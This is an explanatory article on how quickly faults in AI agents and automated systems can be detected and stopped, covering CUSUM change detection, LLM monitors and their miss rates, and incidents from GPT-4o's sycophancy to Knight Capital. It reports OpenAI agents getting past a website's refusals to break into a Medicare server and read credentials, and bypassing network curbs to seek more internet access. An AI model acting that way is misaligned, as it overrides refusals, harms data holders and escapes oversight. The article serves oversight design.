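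CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026) gives an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025, with the fastest at 27 seconds. It describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. A defender who always needs 20 minutes would be quick enough to stop an intruder with the average time but not the fastest one, and these two figures aren't enough to calculate how many intrusions that defender would stop. The average may also overstate intruders' speed, because an intruder removed before moving to another system has no breakout time, and slow intruders are the most likely to be removed that early.

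Breakout time is the wrong limit when the harm is theft. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes one intrusion from the same report in which data began to leave within four minutes of the first access. A defender who responded within a 29-minute limit in that case could have stopped the intruder from spreading and still lost the files.

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, so it measures detection latency. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, publishes a median dwell time each year. The median is less sensitive to extreme cases than a mean, but it leaves out intrusions that nobody discovered. It can also fall without any improvement in monitoring, because ransomware gangs reveal themselves when they demand payment.

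To prevent spread, a defender has to discover the intruder and cut off access within that intrusion's breakout time. A mean breakout time and a median dwell time can't show how often this happened, because they don't compare the two times for each intrusion. CrowdStrike and Mandiant also sell detection, so they benefit when customers believe attackers are fast. The intrusions they see are not a random sample either.

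### Five incidents and a misleading average

An average can hide late stops. In a hypothetical example, a company runs several AI agents, and a circuit breaker halts an agent one minute after an alarm. The company has five incidents in one year.

| Failure | Time to detect (min) | Stop time (min) | Available time (min) | Stopped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | 4 | 5 | 30 | Yes |
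| Paid calls in a loop | 6 | 7 | 40 | Yes |
| Wrong prices on the website | 5 | 6 | 60 | Yes |
| Private offer emailed to all customers | 3 | 4 | 2 | No |
| Deletion of order records | 12 | 13 | 8 | No |
| Average | 6 | 7 | 28 | |

The mean time to detect is 6 minutes and the breaker takes another minute, so the average stop time is 7 minutes. Two of the company's five stops came too late, even though this average is only a quarter of the average available time.

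The late stops had different causes. The email failure set off the quickest alarm of the five, but the company had only two minutes to stop it. The company had eight minutes to stop the deletion, enough for its average stop, but the alarm took twelve that day. A more reliable monitor could have saved the order records. To stop the emails in time, the company would need either a much faster alarm or a delay before messages go out.

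Suppose the company improves its monitors for refunds, paid calls and prices so that each raises an alarm within a minute. If the same five failures happened again, the mean time to detect would fall by 40%, to 3.6 minutes. The company could report this as a large improvement, even though the same two stops would still come too late.

### What to record instead

A more useful record lists each incident's stop time beside its available time, grouped by type of failure. After an incident, staff establish the onset from the logs and record the times of the alarm, the order to stop, the effective stop and the last harm. They also state which harm the stop was meant to prevent and when that harm occurred or would have occurred. After several years, the entry for wrong refunds might show 40 incidents with stop times from 3 to 19 minutes and available times from 25 to 35 minutes, so no stop was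 late.

Rootly's *Incident response metrics* recommends defining when each measurement starts and ends, reporting each level of severity separately, and publishing the median and 90th percentile alongside the mean. Percentiles describe slow stops better than a mean does, but an operator still has to compare a slow stop with the available time to know whether it was too slow.

Nash would rather replace these averages with detailed studies of incidents that include how many people and teams had to coordinate. Such a study can explain why one decision took 40 minutes when most took five, but it still needs a record of times alongside it to show whether the 40 minutes mattered.

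A small number of incidents can't show that late stops are very rare, even if every stop was on time. If future incidents resemble past ones, 40 stops without a late one show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 7% of stops will be late. Lowering that figure to 1% would take about 300 incidents in a row without a late stop. Few operators will ever have that many incidents of one dangerous type, but drills with planted faults can supply more stop times without the harm. For a failure that has never happened, the operator has to estimate the available time from what the agent can reach and how quickly it can act.

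## How fast a fault can be detected

At the online shop, 30 of the 51 minutes of stop time passed before the alarm. The shop could cut that delay by adding up its refunds more often than every half hour. But even a monitor that checks each result as it arrives usually needs time to recognise a fault, because healthy systems also make mistakes, so a few bad results may be chance.

### Why a perfect monitor has to wait

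Suppose an AI agent processes orders and gets 1% of them wrong, until a fault raises its error rate to 5%. A monitor checks every order instantly and never misjudges one. If the trigger stops the agent at the first error, it will catch the fault after 20 orders on average. It will also stop the healthy agent about once every 100 orders, or every ten seconds at ten orders a second.

One remedy is to wait for several errors in a row, as Fowler's software breaker does. A healthy agent makes three errors in a row only about once in a million actions, so false stops would be rare. But the faulty agent, with an error rate of 5%, would take about 8,400 actions on average to make three in a row. That is 14 minutes at ten actions a second and nearly six days at one action a minute. The rule is slow because every success resets the count to zero, discarding the evidence of earlier errors.

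Quickest change detection is the field of statistics that looks for rules to detect a change in a stream of data as soon as possible while keeping false alarms below a chosen frequency. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, traces much of it to CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a rule E. S. Page published in 1954.

### Page's CUSUM rule

CUSUM keeps a running score of the evidence for a fault. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) gives the rule in a form that takes four steps:

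1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each action, divide the probability of its result under the fault by the probability of the same result in normal operation. Add the natural logarithm of that ratio to the score.
3. If the score has fallen below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a preset threshold.

For the order agent, an error is five times as likely under the fault (5% against 1%), so each error adds ln 5, or 1.61. A success is slightly less likely under the fault (95% against 99%), so each success subtracts 0.041. A short run might go like this:

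| What the agent does | Change in score | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A long series of successes | None, already at zero | 0 |
| One error | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 20 successes | −0.82 | 0.78 |
| One error | +1.61 | 2.39 |
| 5 successes | −0.21 | 2.19 |
| One error | +1.61 | 3.80 |
| 100 successes | Falls to the floor | 0 |

About 40 successes cancel the effect of one error on the score. A healthy agent makes an error every 100 actions on average, so its score keeps returning to zero. After the fault, it makes an error about every 20 actions. Each error adds 1.61 to the score and the 19 successes between errors subtract only 0.78, so the score rises by about 0.041 per action until it reaches the threshold.

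The reset in step 3 prevents earlier healthy actions from delaying the detection of a new fault. Without it, 10,000 healthy actions would lower the score to about −247, and the faulty agent would need about 6,000 actions just to bring it back to zero.

### The smallest achievable delay

The average climb of 0.041 per action is a quantity with its own name, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence each observation carries, on average, that the fault has begun. To calculate it, take each possible result's contribution to the score and weight it by how often that result occurs under the fault:

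divergence = 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0413

If the fault did not change the results, the divergence would be zero. It is measured in nats, which are like bits but use the natural logarithm.

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden connected this quantity to the speed of detection. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, describes his measure of delay as a worst case. It averages over what happens after the fault, but assumes that the fault began at the worst moment, after the least helpful history. Lorden showed that when false alarms are rare, no rule can do much better on this measure than:

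smallest average delay ≈ ln(mean number of observations between false alarms) ÷ divergence

He also showed that CUSUM comes close to this limit. According to *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, later work proved that, at any given frequency of false alarms, no rule has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that, in the formula, the limit on false alarms sets how much evidence the rule must collect, and the divergence is the amount each observation supplies.

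If the order agent's operator accepts one false alarm per million actions, the logarithm is 13.82, and the delay is 13.82 ÷ 0.0413, or about 335 actions. That takes 34 seconds at ten actions a second and over five and a half hours at one action a minute.

The formula is approximate and overestimates the delay here. It corresponds to an alarm threshold of 13.82, at which a healthy agent would trigger far fewer than one false alarm per million actions. Lowering the threshold to about 9.6 would raise the rate to one per million and shorten the average delay to about 225 actions. The estimate of 335 actions is the right order of magnitude for this fault, though a well-tuned monitor could cut the delay by a third.

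The size of the change affects the delay much more than the limit on false alarms does. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 56 actions to the delay. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) uses the same formula and concludes that delays are long for faint changes and short for large ones. The table applies the formula to other faults in the order agent, again with one false alarm per million actions.

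| Error rate after the fault | Divergence | Delay in actions | At ten a second | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0039 | 3,530 | 6 minutes | 2½ days |
| 5% | 0.041 | 335 | 34 seconds | 5½ hours |
| 20% | 0.43 | 32 | 3 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 100% | 4.6 | 3 | 0.3 seconds | 3 minutes |

The delay for a 2% error rate also assumes that the operator designed the rule for that fault. If the score was designed for a rise to 5%, each error adds 1.61, but at a true rate of 2% errors are too rare to offset the reductions from successes. The score therefore tends to drift back to zero, and only a chance cluster of errors will trip it. It tends to rise only when the error rate is above 2.5%. An operator who also wants to catch small faults can run several scores side by side, but each one adds some false alarms.

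A faster agent reveals a fault sooner but also does harm faster. The order agent makes about 17 errors in 335 actions, whether those actions take seconds or hours. If each error does the same harm, the total harm before the alarm doesn't depend on the agent's pace. Pace does matter when there is an external deadline. If an agent processes one order a minute and develops a fault at noon, it will have processed only 300 more orders when a courier collects the parcels at 5 p.m., and the alarm probably won't have sounded.

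Operators can speed up detection by pooling results. If 1,000 copies of the slow agent share the same fault, together they take the 335 actions needed to detect it in about 20 seconds. Pooling does not help if only one copy is faulty, because the other 999 dilute its errors. The operator then needs a separate score for each copy, and each score must produce a thousandth as many false alarms to keep the total unchanged. That adds about 167 actions to the delay, or nearly three hours at one action a minute.

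### When one sign is enough

A single observation is enough to detect a fault if a faulty system always produces a particular result and a healthy one almost never does. If the result has a one-in-a-million chance in normal operation and is certain under the fault, observing it once provides 13.8 nats of evidence, which is all the rule requires. Ground-fault breakers work on this principle, since a healthy circuit does not leak current.

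The online shop could have used such a sign. Its refund policy covers only purchases from the last 30 days, so a program could have checked each refund against the purchase date in the sales records and raised the alarm at 09:04, on the first wrong refund. If the alarm had triggered the stop automatically, and the stop had still taken six minutes to take effect, the agent would have ordered 12 wrong refunds instead of 94. The program would have needed its own copy of the 30-day limit, because the fault was in the policy file the agent read.

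*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that use tools, which requires every figure an agent states to trace back to a tool's output. A single figure with no source is strong evidence that the agent invented it, so a monitor does not need to wait for a second. These checks only cover rules that can be stated exactly, so they cannot determine whether a summary is fair or advice is sound.

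A rare sign can also be slow to appear. If a fault produces it in one response out of 1,000, it takes 1,000 responses on average for the sign to first appear. A service with millions of users generates that many quickly, but a company running one agent on its accounts may need weeks.

### Monitors for deployed models and agents

Several papers from 2026 apply these methods to language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring a deployed model as change detection, and notes that the data are far from the textbook case. Users, prompts and retrieved documents change over time even without a fault. Each result may depend on earlier ones, and behaviour may keep shifting after a fault begins. When agents learn as they work, even the normal error rate may change.

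The shortest theoretical delays are for hallucination, where a model begins to state things that are untrue or unsupported. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses 33 measurements taken at each token, a word or part of a word. It estimates that each token after the onset carries about 3.5 nats, some 85 times as much as one of the order agent's actions. The paper's figures imply a limit of roughly one false alarm per 100 tokens, and at that rate the smallest possible delay is between one and two tokens. An automatic stop would need a far stricter limit, since many answers run to hundreds of tokens. At one false alarm per million tokens, the same formula gives a delay of about four tokens. These delays are theoretical minimums based on a simplified model of the data, so a working monitor will be slower, but it could clearly still be fast enough to interrupt a sentence.

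Monitors that follow whole conversations are slower. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the main version of the monitor averages a quality measure over the last 20 turns. Its threshold is set so that at most 5% of stable conversations raise an alarm, and a detection counts as successful if it comes within 33 turns of the change. At one turn a minute, a successful detection could take up to 33 minutes. A 5% false-alarm rate is conventional in research but high for a large service, because 10,000 stable conversations a day could produce up to 500 false alarms.

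The choice of measurement affects false alarms as much as the threshold does. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) tests a monitor that counts misses, cases where the set of answers a system returns leaves out the correct one. In one simulation, the model's internal scores shifted but every miss stayed the same, so users were unaffected. The new monitor raised an alarm in 0.3% of runs, compared with 96.9% for a rival method. It also caught harmful changes about as often as versions of CUSUM that knew the faulty miss rate in advance, except when the change was very small. However, counting misses requires someone to establish the right answer, and if that takes a day, it adds a day to the detection delay.

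Good measurements of detection delay are still scarce. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) lists them as future work, because measuring delay requires knowing when the fault began. Researchers would have to plant faults at known points or ask people to mark where the reasoning went wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which also uses CUSUM, cautions that results from different monitors are not comparable, since each team tests its own agents on its own tasks.

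AI News reports that an OpenAI system built on GPT-5.4 reviews the work of the company's internal coding agents and flags misbehaviour within 30 minutes. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it about 15 minutes later, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax. OpenAI then found similar cases that the system had missed or rated as less serious than they were. A 15-minute delay is short enough to limit many failures, such as the accounting agent's hour of paid calls, but too long to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

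### Faults that no monitor catches

All these delays assume that the monitor measures something the fault changes. If the measurements look the same before and after the fault, the divergence is zero and waiting longer will not help. In three recent cases, detection took days or weeks, and something other than an automatic trigger revealed the fault each time.

#### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

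OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

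Detection took about three days, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the fault was not found sooner. The company's automated evaluations had looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

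A more sensitive trigger on the same data might have made matters worse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it believes this helped cause the fault, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A breaker set to trip when approval fell would not have tripped while the model was flattering people into approving. People found the fault by examining how the model behaved in real use. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process, so a repeat of this fault should show up before launch.

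#### Anthropic's three bugs, August–September 2025

Detection was slower in Anthropic's case, although the fault did make answers worse. On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) puts the initial share at 0.8% of the model's requests. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug much worse, and at its peak on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

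Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Engineers deployed the first fixes on 2 and 4 September, and on 12 September the company announced on its status page that they had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

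A hypothetical calculation helps explain why the fault went unnoticed at first. Suppose reviewers find fault with 10% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.08%, and reviewers would have to grade about 1.3 million answers for that rise to be three times the typical chance variation. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 11.6%, and about 3,200 answers are enough. A twentyfold increase in the share of misrouted requests therefore reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 400.

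The fault was clearer in individual users' experience than in the overall rate, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. A minority of people got one poor answer after another, while most saw nothing unusual. A monitor that scored each user's session separately might have detected the pattern sooner, but with more false alarms. Anthropic adds that its evaluations failed to detect the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported.

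One of the later bugs had an almost unmistakable symptom, occasional Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. It was released on 25 August and still took eight days to remove, because there was no automatic check for stray characters. Anthropic has since added one. It also plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which would have had a better chance of catching the routing error.

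#### The Medicare portal, June–August 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent, an internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, had the task of researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The website refused some of the agent's requests, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. The agent then found a way to run commands on the server and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

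OpenAI identified the break-in on 11 August, according to Mediafax, a detection delay of 54 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, places the access between about four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. If the aim was to prevent unauthorised access, the time available had run out by about five that morning.

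OpenAI found the Medicare access after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Staff had seen warning signs before that attack and decided not to act on them. OpenAI then searched its records of billions of earlier training and testing runs for similar behaviour, which revealed the Medicare access. The Australian government only learned of it from an email that OpenAI sent on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

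The evidence had been in OpenAI's records since June, so this fault was silent only because nobody was looking for it. An agent that gets past a refusal and starts running commands on someone else's server is much easier to notice than a small rise in an error rate, and a monitor could in principle have caught it within minutes. Security monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute caught a comparable problem on 28 July 2026, when an OpenAI model under test began using real outside accounts and services. According to OpenAI, the monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

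Even after the discovery, it took time to establish what the agent had done. OpenAI told the Australian agency by email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. But its public statement later that month, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI had extended its search back to November 2025, so the company may still find faults that went unnoticed for most of a year.

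## From alarm to effective stop

After an alarm, a person or a program still has to accept it as real, choose what to stop and send the order. The order then has to reach every running copy of the agent, every job it has left in a queue, every credential it can use and every outside service that acts for it. At the online shop, 21 of the 51 minutes passed after the monitor alerted the duty manager.

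### Accepting the alarm and choosing what to stop

An alarm needs someone responsible for acting on it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, tells teams to decide before deployment who monitors an agent, who reviews incidents and who can stop the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. At the shop, the manager spent three minutes reaching the one colleague with access to the kill switch. Giving the manager access too would have saved those minutes with almost no downside.

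The wait can be much longer at night. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of all hours, so if faults occur evenly, an agent that runs around the clock will develop most of them outside office hours. The NCSC published further advice on agents on 20 August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC suggests organisations first run experiments during office hours, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

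Whoever accepts the alarm may still decide against stopping, as OpenAI staff did when they saw warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

Choosing what to stop also takes time. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A narrow stop interrupts less useful work, but the operator must first find out where the fault is, while the widest stop requires only knowing that a fault exists. The shop's manager spent 12 minutes reading a sample of refunds, which cost $1,200 in further wrong payments. Suspending all refunds at 09:30 and reading the sample afterwards would have avoided most of that loss, though customers with valid claims would have waited a little longer. The choice is harder when other work depends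 on the same service, because stopping it also causes harm.

A third option is to hold only the suspicious action until someone reviews it. Anthropic's monitoring can stall risky actions, according to Axios, and while an action is on hold, a slow decision only delays it. This works only for actions the monitor flags. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. It caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 of them every time.

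### What keeps running after the agent stops

Ending a program doesn't cancel the requests it has already sent to other programs. When the shop's agent orders a refund, the payment service adds the refund to its own queue, confirms the order, and pays the refund when its turn comes, without further input from the agent. Programmers design queues this way so that a customer's refund isn't lost if the program that ordered it crashes. Killing the agent has the same effect on the queue as a crash, so any refunds it ordered by mistake are still paid.

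An agent can leave other things behind as well.

| What remains | Why it outlasts the agent | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Queued jobs | Another program carries them out | Pausing or emptying the queue |
| Scheduled tasks | The computer's timer starts them | Deleting the schedule |
| Programs the agent started | They can run as separate processes | Ending each one, or shutting down the machine |
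| A new copy of the agent | Supervising software restarts programs that crash | Changing the supervisor's instructions |
| Access tokens | Some services accept them until they expire | Revoking them where possible, or waiting |
| Jobs accepted by another company | They run on that company's computers | Cancelling through that company |

The NCSC's August advice covers part of this list. Turner quotes the NCSC as saying that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It adds that stopping the AI process may not be enough, and calls for controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent off from the model behind it. Without the model, an agent can't choose its next step, but a script it has already started can keep running. Cutting network access stops that script from reaching anything outside. Neither measure stops a refund already in the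 payment service's queue, so an operator also needs a way to pause the services that receive the agent's instructions.

The advice is provisional. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

Revoking credentials may not end access immediately, because many services issue temporary tokens and accept them until they expire, without checking with the issuer. If tokens last an hour and the operator blocks renewals at a random moment, a stolen or copied token will work for another 30 minutes on average, and for an hour at worst. With five-minute tokens, the worst case is five minutes. This is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to give credentials the shortest workable lifetime. The agency also suggests a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that adds the credential to each request. The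 agent then never holds the credential, and closing the proxy ends the agent's access at once.

Running many copies slows a stop further, because the stop is complete only when the last copy has halted. Suppose each copy checks a central setting once a minute. A single copy will receive a stop order after 30 seconds on average. Among 99 copies that check at unrelated moments, the last will receive it after 59 seconds on average, so a drill with one copy would underestimate the delay by about half. Some copies may never receive the order. If each has one chance in 1,000 of missing it, independently of the others, an operator with 1,000 copies has a 63% chance of leaving at least one running.

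An operator can avoid that problem by making permission to run expire. Each copy might need a new authorisation every five minutes, and the operator would stop them all by issuing no more. A copy that lost contact would then halt even though no stop order could reach it. The design also gives actuation latency a guaranteed maximum, which safety engineers need for their worst-case calculations. However, a breakdown in the authorisation service would halt healthy agents too.

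The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 to build a similar rule into AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. According to Axios, the center says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against attempts to get around them, and that the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. The proposal is therefore still some way from giving operators a usable stop.

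### OpenAI's training run of 20 September 2026

The agent that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September 2026 was assigned to find a particular person from details in a public blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report on the incident.

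Monitoring flagged the access after about 15 minutes, by Mediafax's account, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it kept going. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement.

If the reviewer acknowledged the alert within a few minutes, this last stage took about nine tenths of the total time. Even if the acknowledgement took 15 minutes longer, this stage would still have taken five sixths of the total. An instant alarm would have shortened the incident by less than a tenth.

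OpenAI said that the failure of the automatic stop led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. This suggests that much of the delay came from deciding whether to stop, although Business Standard gives no separate time for the order to stop. When an automatic stop doesn't act, staff may think either that the mechanism is broken or that the case didn't meet its rule. A stop installed to remove decision latency can therefore increase it when the stop fails.

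The outside chatbot first answered successfully when the agent sent a test question about the capital of France. The agent then sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for ways to reach more of the internet. The agent's script waited up to 19 seconds for each answer, so 18 questions in a row would have required less than six minutes of waiting. The agent could have finished all 18 before the alarm, but it may have paused between them, and Business Standard does not report when it sent the last one.

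If the agent had already finished asking questions when the alarm came, stopping it immediately would have prevented none of them. The delay of two and a half hours would still have mattered because of what the agent might have done next, especially if one of the four requests for more access had succeeded. If the agent was still asking questions, the delay also let more of them through. In both cases the recorded harm was small, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier ones.

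OpenAI also said its safety case, the argument that the training was safe to run, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring did detect the access in this instance, but that didn't end the run. A safety case that relies on detection also needs evidence that the stop will work and of how long it will take.

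A second timer would be a simple addition. If the run hasn't halted within a minute of the order, the system alerts staff that the stop has failed and that they must act, or it shuts down something larger. Power grids have long used this arrangement. When a breaker fails to open, a backup relay trips the breakers around it.

A backup can greatly reduce the average stopping time even if the automatic stop rarely fails. Suppose the automatic stop works in 95% of cases and takes one minute, while in the other 5% staff need 150 minutes to stop the system. The average is about 8.5 minutes, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the rare failures. A backup that stopped the system within five minutes in those cases would reduce the average to 1.2 minutes or less.

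OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. For this fault they are better than a faster stop, because they work before any question leaves. The company also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

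Staff at Knight Capital, an American broker, also saw the problem early and stopped it late, but there each extra minute was very expensive. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a faulty program sent millions of unwanted share orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

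Knight's router took each customer order and split it into smaller orders for the exchanges. It once had a function that counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete. That count was in effect an automatic stop. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the count to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code. In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, and on the eighth server that setting switched on the abandoned function, which no longer had its count.

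| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins sending emails that name the error. Staff receive 97 before the market opens. |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens. Senior staff see a large volume of positions building up in one account. |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while the router keeps trading. They remove the new software from the seven correct servers. |
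| About 10:15 a.m. | The router stops sending the orders. |

The first visible sign was an email sent 89 minutes before the market opened, early enough to prevent the whole loss. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Like the shop's payment log, they contained the evidence, but nobody was assigned to check them.

Once trading began, people noticed the growing positions almost immediately, so detection took very little of the 45 minutes. The account had a limit of $2 million. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate, positions grew by $2 million in less than a second. A breaker tied to the limit would have tripped almost at once, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't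 display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it, and the screen fell behind on busy days.

One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns that halted certain strategies if their profit or loss went past a limit. Separately, another part of the order system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router. Knight could therefore detect completed orders and stop some trading automatically, but it hadn't linked the two for the router's orders.

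Knight's staff made things worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working. This exposed the old function on those servers too, and further customer orders triggered it. Going back to an earlier version helps only if that version was sound, as it was when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, but Knight's earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

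If the loss had built up evenly, each minute would have cost about $10 million, and disconnecting five minutes after the opening would have saved around $400 million. The actual saving could have been larger, because the failed repair probably made the later minutes worse than the earlier ones and a bigger position usually costs proportionately more to sell off. Knight had a reason to hesitate, since it handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares and disconnecting a router interrupts genuine orders. But with a written rule agreed in advance, staff would not have had to weigh that disruption for the first time while the orders were going out.

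### OpenAI's response targets

OpenAI now has such a rule, adopted after the Hugging Face attack. Axios described the procedure on 10 September 2026, ten days before OpenAI's agent reached the outside chatbot. An AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem, and alerts staff if the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

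Under this rule, which a person or a timer must still enforce, an unresolved question leads to a stop. Confusion about whether to halt the September run would therefore have been grounds for halting it after half an hour. If the procedure applied to that run, the response took five times as long as the procedure allowed.

AI News reported that OpenAI's monitor needs 30 minutes to flag misbehaviour by the company's internal coding agents. Adding the two figures gives up to an hour from onset to the order to pause, not counting any time the pause needs to take effect. An hour would be soon enough for a slow fault like the GPT-4o update, but too late to save anything in the accounting agent's loop.

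OpenAI could shorten this delay by pausing first and using the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what share of alarms are real. Suppose a half-hour pause costs $500 in lost work, and a real fault does $3,000 of harm in the same time, as at the shop. If reviews take the full half hour, pausing first is cheaper when more than one alarm in seven is real. For an agent that could do irreversible damage, a much smaller share of real alarms would justify pausing first.

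OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. After the Hugging Face attack, it also said it was using much more computing power to monitor chains of thought so that it could intervene more quickly. That should speed up detection. On 20 September, though, detection was already the shorter part of the delay, and the automatic stop failed.

### Which rules set a time?

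Few legal rules specify how fast a stop must be. The clearest figure comes from RTS 6, the European Union's standards for automated trading, which require an investment firm's monitoring to raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The standards also require a "kill functionality" that lets the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those already waiting at an exchange. But the five-second limit applies only to the alert, and the standards don't put a number on "immediately". A firm could therefore meet the alert deadline and still take 45 minutes to decide whether to cancel its orders.

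The American rule that Knight broke instead requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control just before orders left for the market. A check at that point doesn't have to act faster than harm builds up, because a rejected order never goes out. The rule had been in force for less than two years when Knight failed, and the case, which the firm settled for $12 million, was the first brought under it, according to the SEC (2013). Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met the rule, but the review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and didn't cover what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

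AI law is less specific. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, provides for a stop button or similar procedure that lets people halt a high-risk system in a safe state. It sets no maximum time for the alarm, the decision or the halt. A button that takes an hour to stop every copy of the system might satisfy the wording, though a regulator could argue that it isn't effective oversight if the system does damage in minutes.

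In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the official record of the bill, H.R. 9917. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Companies would also have to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* describes the required shutdown as one "at short notice", a phrase that gives engineers no specific time limit to test against.

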